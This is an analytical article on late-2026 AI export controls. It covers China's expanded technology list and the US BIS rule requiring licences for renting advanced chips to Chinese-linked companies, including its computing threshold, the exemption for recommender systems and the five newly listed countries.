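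Even if licences were automatic, Chinese officials would learn about each release in advance and could later make approval harder to get. That could matter as much to Washington as to Beijing, because if China stopped approving such releases, an American control on closed models could cause a much longer delay.

### The reasons China gave

The ministry explained the cyber entries better than the others. According to Xinhua, the spokesperson said that technology for generating malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, or to bypass national security defences. The spokesperson also said that non-state actors or other malicious groups might obtain it and endanger China and everyone else. The ministry also wants AI to stay under human control.

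That names a kind of actor, a capability, a set of targets and a harm, which is more than Lutnick put in his letter to Anthropic. But it doesn't fit well with the rest of the list. A criminal who wants help with hacking can use a Chinese model online or download one, and the proposal would prevent neither. It would mainly stop a foreign company from buying an unpublished model or the business that made it.

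The Manus case probably explains this better than hacking does. Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus said in August that the deal was off. Rong argues that the case pushed Beijing to write down which technologies count as core national assets. Three of the four triggers for registration concern ownership, control or licensing, which fits that account.

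Chinese analysts were fairly open about this purpose. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that they consider the update necessary for national security and to prevent the outflow of core technologies, and that they said it would not obstruct global exchange. The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, but it promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so diplomacy plays some part.

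The exemptions may also reflect pressure from Chinese companies. During the earlier consultations, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that the industry had warned regulators about tighter controls. It also noted that downloadable weights had helped Chinese models gain users abroad. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before it published the draft.

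### The November rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could rent one in Malaysia, because BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export.

BIS put *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) into effect on 19 November. The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order required BIS to use that name. The term does not limit the rule to machines more intelligent than people.

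A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers a data centre that already has its chips and later takes on such customers, because US export rules treat a change in how someone uses an item as a transfer, even if the item does not move.

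BIS was able to restrict rentals without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act because the licence requirement applies to the chips rather than to remote access. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), thinks the rule narrows BIS's old position considerably but does not entirely overturn it. The legal position of a Chinese company that asks an American chatbot a question is much the same as before.

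Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements are contestable, so companies that relied on the old advice may object to any suggestion that they broke the law.

BIS will consider each application individually, whereas it normally refuses applications to ship the fastest chips to China. A Chinese company might therefore be allowed to rent a chip that it would not be allowed to buy.

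### How much computing power is significant

The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million. An Nvidia H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre could therefore provide 757 of these chips without a licence. The 2025 diffusion rule would have let a single buyer order more than twice as many each year without counting towards a national cap. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. An operator also cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign-made server, no matter how small a share of the server's value the chips make up.

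BIS says the rule covers a level of computing power that companies can use to train or run advanced models, which are very different tasks. At 40 percent of full speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a strong model in 2024, in about four months. If BIS is mainly worried about the training of leading models, its threshold is far lower than it needs to be.

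The figure of 758 H200s makes more sense for running models. Ten H200s have enough memory for one copy of Kimi K3, so 758 could hold 75 copies, more than two for each target of the spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025.

But separate copies of a model do not need to share a building or a network. Ten unconnected data centres with 700 H200s each could run a total of 700 copies of Kimi K3 without any of them reaching the limit. The provision on linked sites works better against training, because chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly. A similar weakness in the 2023 chip limits allowed exports of the H20.

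### The harms and the exemption for recommender systems

BIS says that Chinese and other restricted companies could use the rented chips for models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples are weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation". In BIS's account, a company rents chips in a third country and uses them to train or run a model. This describes the actors and the first steps toward harm more clearly than most earlier chip rules did. BIS then links the model to weapons in much the same way as before, without naming a military task that needs 758 chips.

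The exemption for commercial recommender systems is more unusual. These programs choose which videos, posts or products to show each user, and companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, need many chips to train and run them. BIS exempts them because "these functions do not pose the same national security threat".

In principle, a threat model makes this kind of decision possible. BIS compared two uses of the same chip and exempted one because it was less dangerous. Recommending videos does not help anyone design a missile, and the exemption lets data centres keep a good deal of harmless business. However, disinformation is on BIS's own list, and a recommender system determines which messages people see. In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, partly because lawmakers feared that Beijing could use the app's recommendations to influence Americans.

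BIS could reasonably reply that this danger comes from controlling a popular app and has little to do with where the app's owner rents chips, but it would need more than one sentence to explain why.

Enforcement is a bigger problem, because the exemption depends on what the chips are used for, and supporters of the 2022 chip controls thought nobody could police that kind of distinction. A customer could rent 5,000 chips to recommend videos and start training a language model on them the next day. The data centre's owner knows who the customer is and how much electricity the chips use, but in an ordinary rental it may not see which programs they run.

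The categories also overlap. Some companies now build recommender systems in much the same way as language models, and an online shop might use a chatbot to suggest products. An operator would have to decide whether that chatbot is a recommender system, and could lose access to American chips if it decided wrongly.

BIS could still partly enforce the exemption. It could require operators to keep exempt customers on separate machines, record what software those customers load, and let auditors check the records. Morrison Foerster already suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve customers from embargoed countries. The two uses might also differ in how heavily they use the chips and how much data the chips exchange, although a cheating customer could try to disguise this. Such checks would probably catch a company that diverted thousands of chips for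 months more easily than one that diverted a few dozen for a weekend.

### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. It exempts companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter reports the sales. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

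In its summary of the rule, BIS justifies the choice by saying that the five "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The public evidence of this risk is reasonably good for Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to reports it cites, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and delayed adding the company to the Entity List by months. The department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on 23 November, after the affair became public.

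None of this explains why Brazil is on the list. BIS may have intelligence about smuggling there, or it may expect Chinese companies to move to Brazil once chips are harder to get in Southeast Asia. If BIS published how many chips had disappeared in each country, outsiders could judge whether the list was too long or too short, and the five governments would know what they have to improve to get off it.

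They have good reason to want to know, because BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status under US export controls or further licence requirements. Still, the diffusion rule would have capped sales to most countries, including all five.

The exception for American companies is defensible, since Washington can inspect and punish them more easily. It also gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over local competitors in five growing markets, whether or not that was the purpose. Under the other part of the rule, an American company still needs a licence to rent significant computing power to Chinese customers.

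### Support, opposition and Congress

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Rhodium Group interprets this wording as a sign that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken control of the policy, days before President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

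The two sides disagree about how AI will develop as well as about China. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, which could give the leading country a decisive advantage. They also argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China does too. Jensen Huang and others expect more gradual progress and think strict controls would push China towards self-sufficiency sooner.

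Rhodium Group estimated how a looser and a stricter policy would change the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the US government enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

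| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The stricter policy makes a large difference in either case, but the estimate combines the effects of three measures, so it does not isolate the effect of the November rule. The estimate is also of the American lead, and a larger lead reduces the harms BIS named only if those harms depend on computing power that China would then lack. Rhodium Group expects a muddled compromise, partly because the administration fears Chinese retaliation. Officials could easily carry out such a compromise because they review licences individually and could approve more rentals without changing the rule.

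Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the treatment of linked sites to be among the main issues. The firm also notes predictions of intense oversight by Congress, where the Democrats won the November elections.

Two bills introduced before the elections differ on whether BIS must find a risk. BIS could probably meet the "serious risk" test in the Remote Access Security Act with the list of harms in its November rule, whereas the AI Overwatch Act would require no finding about harm. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.
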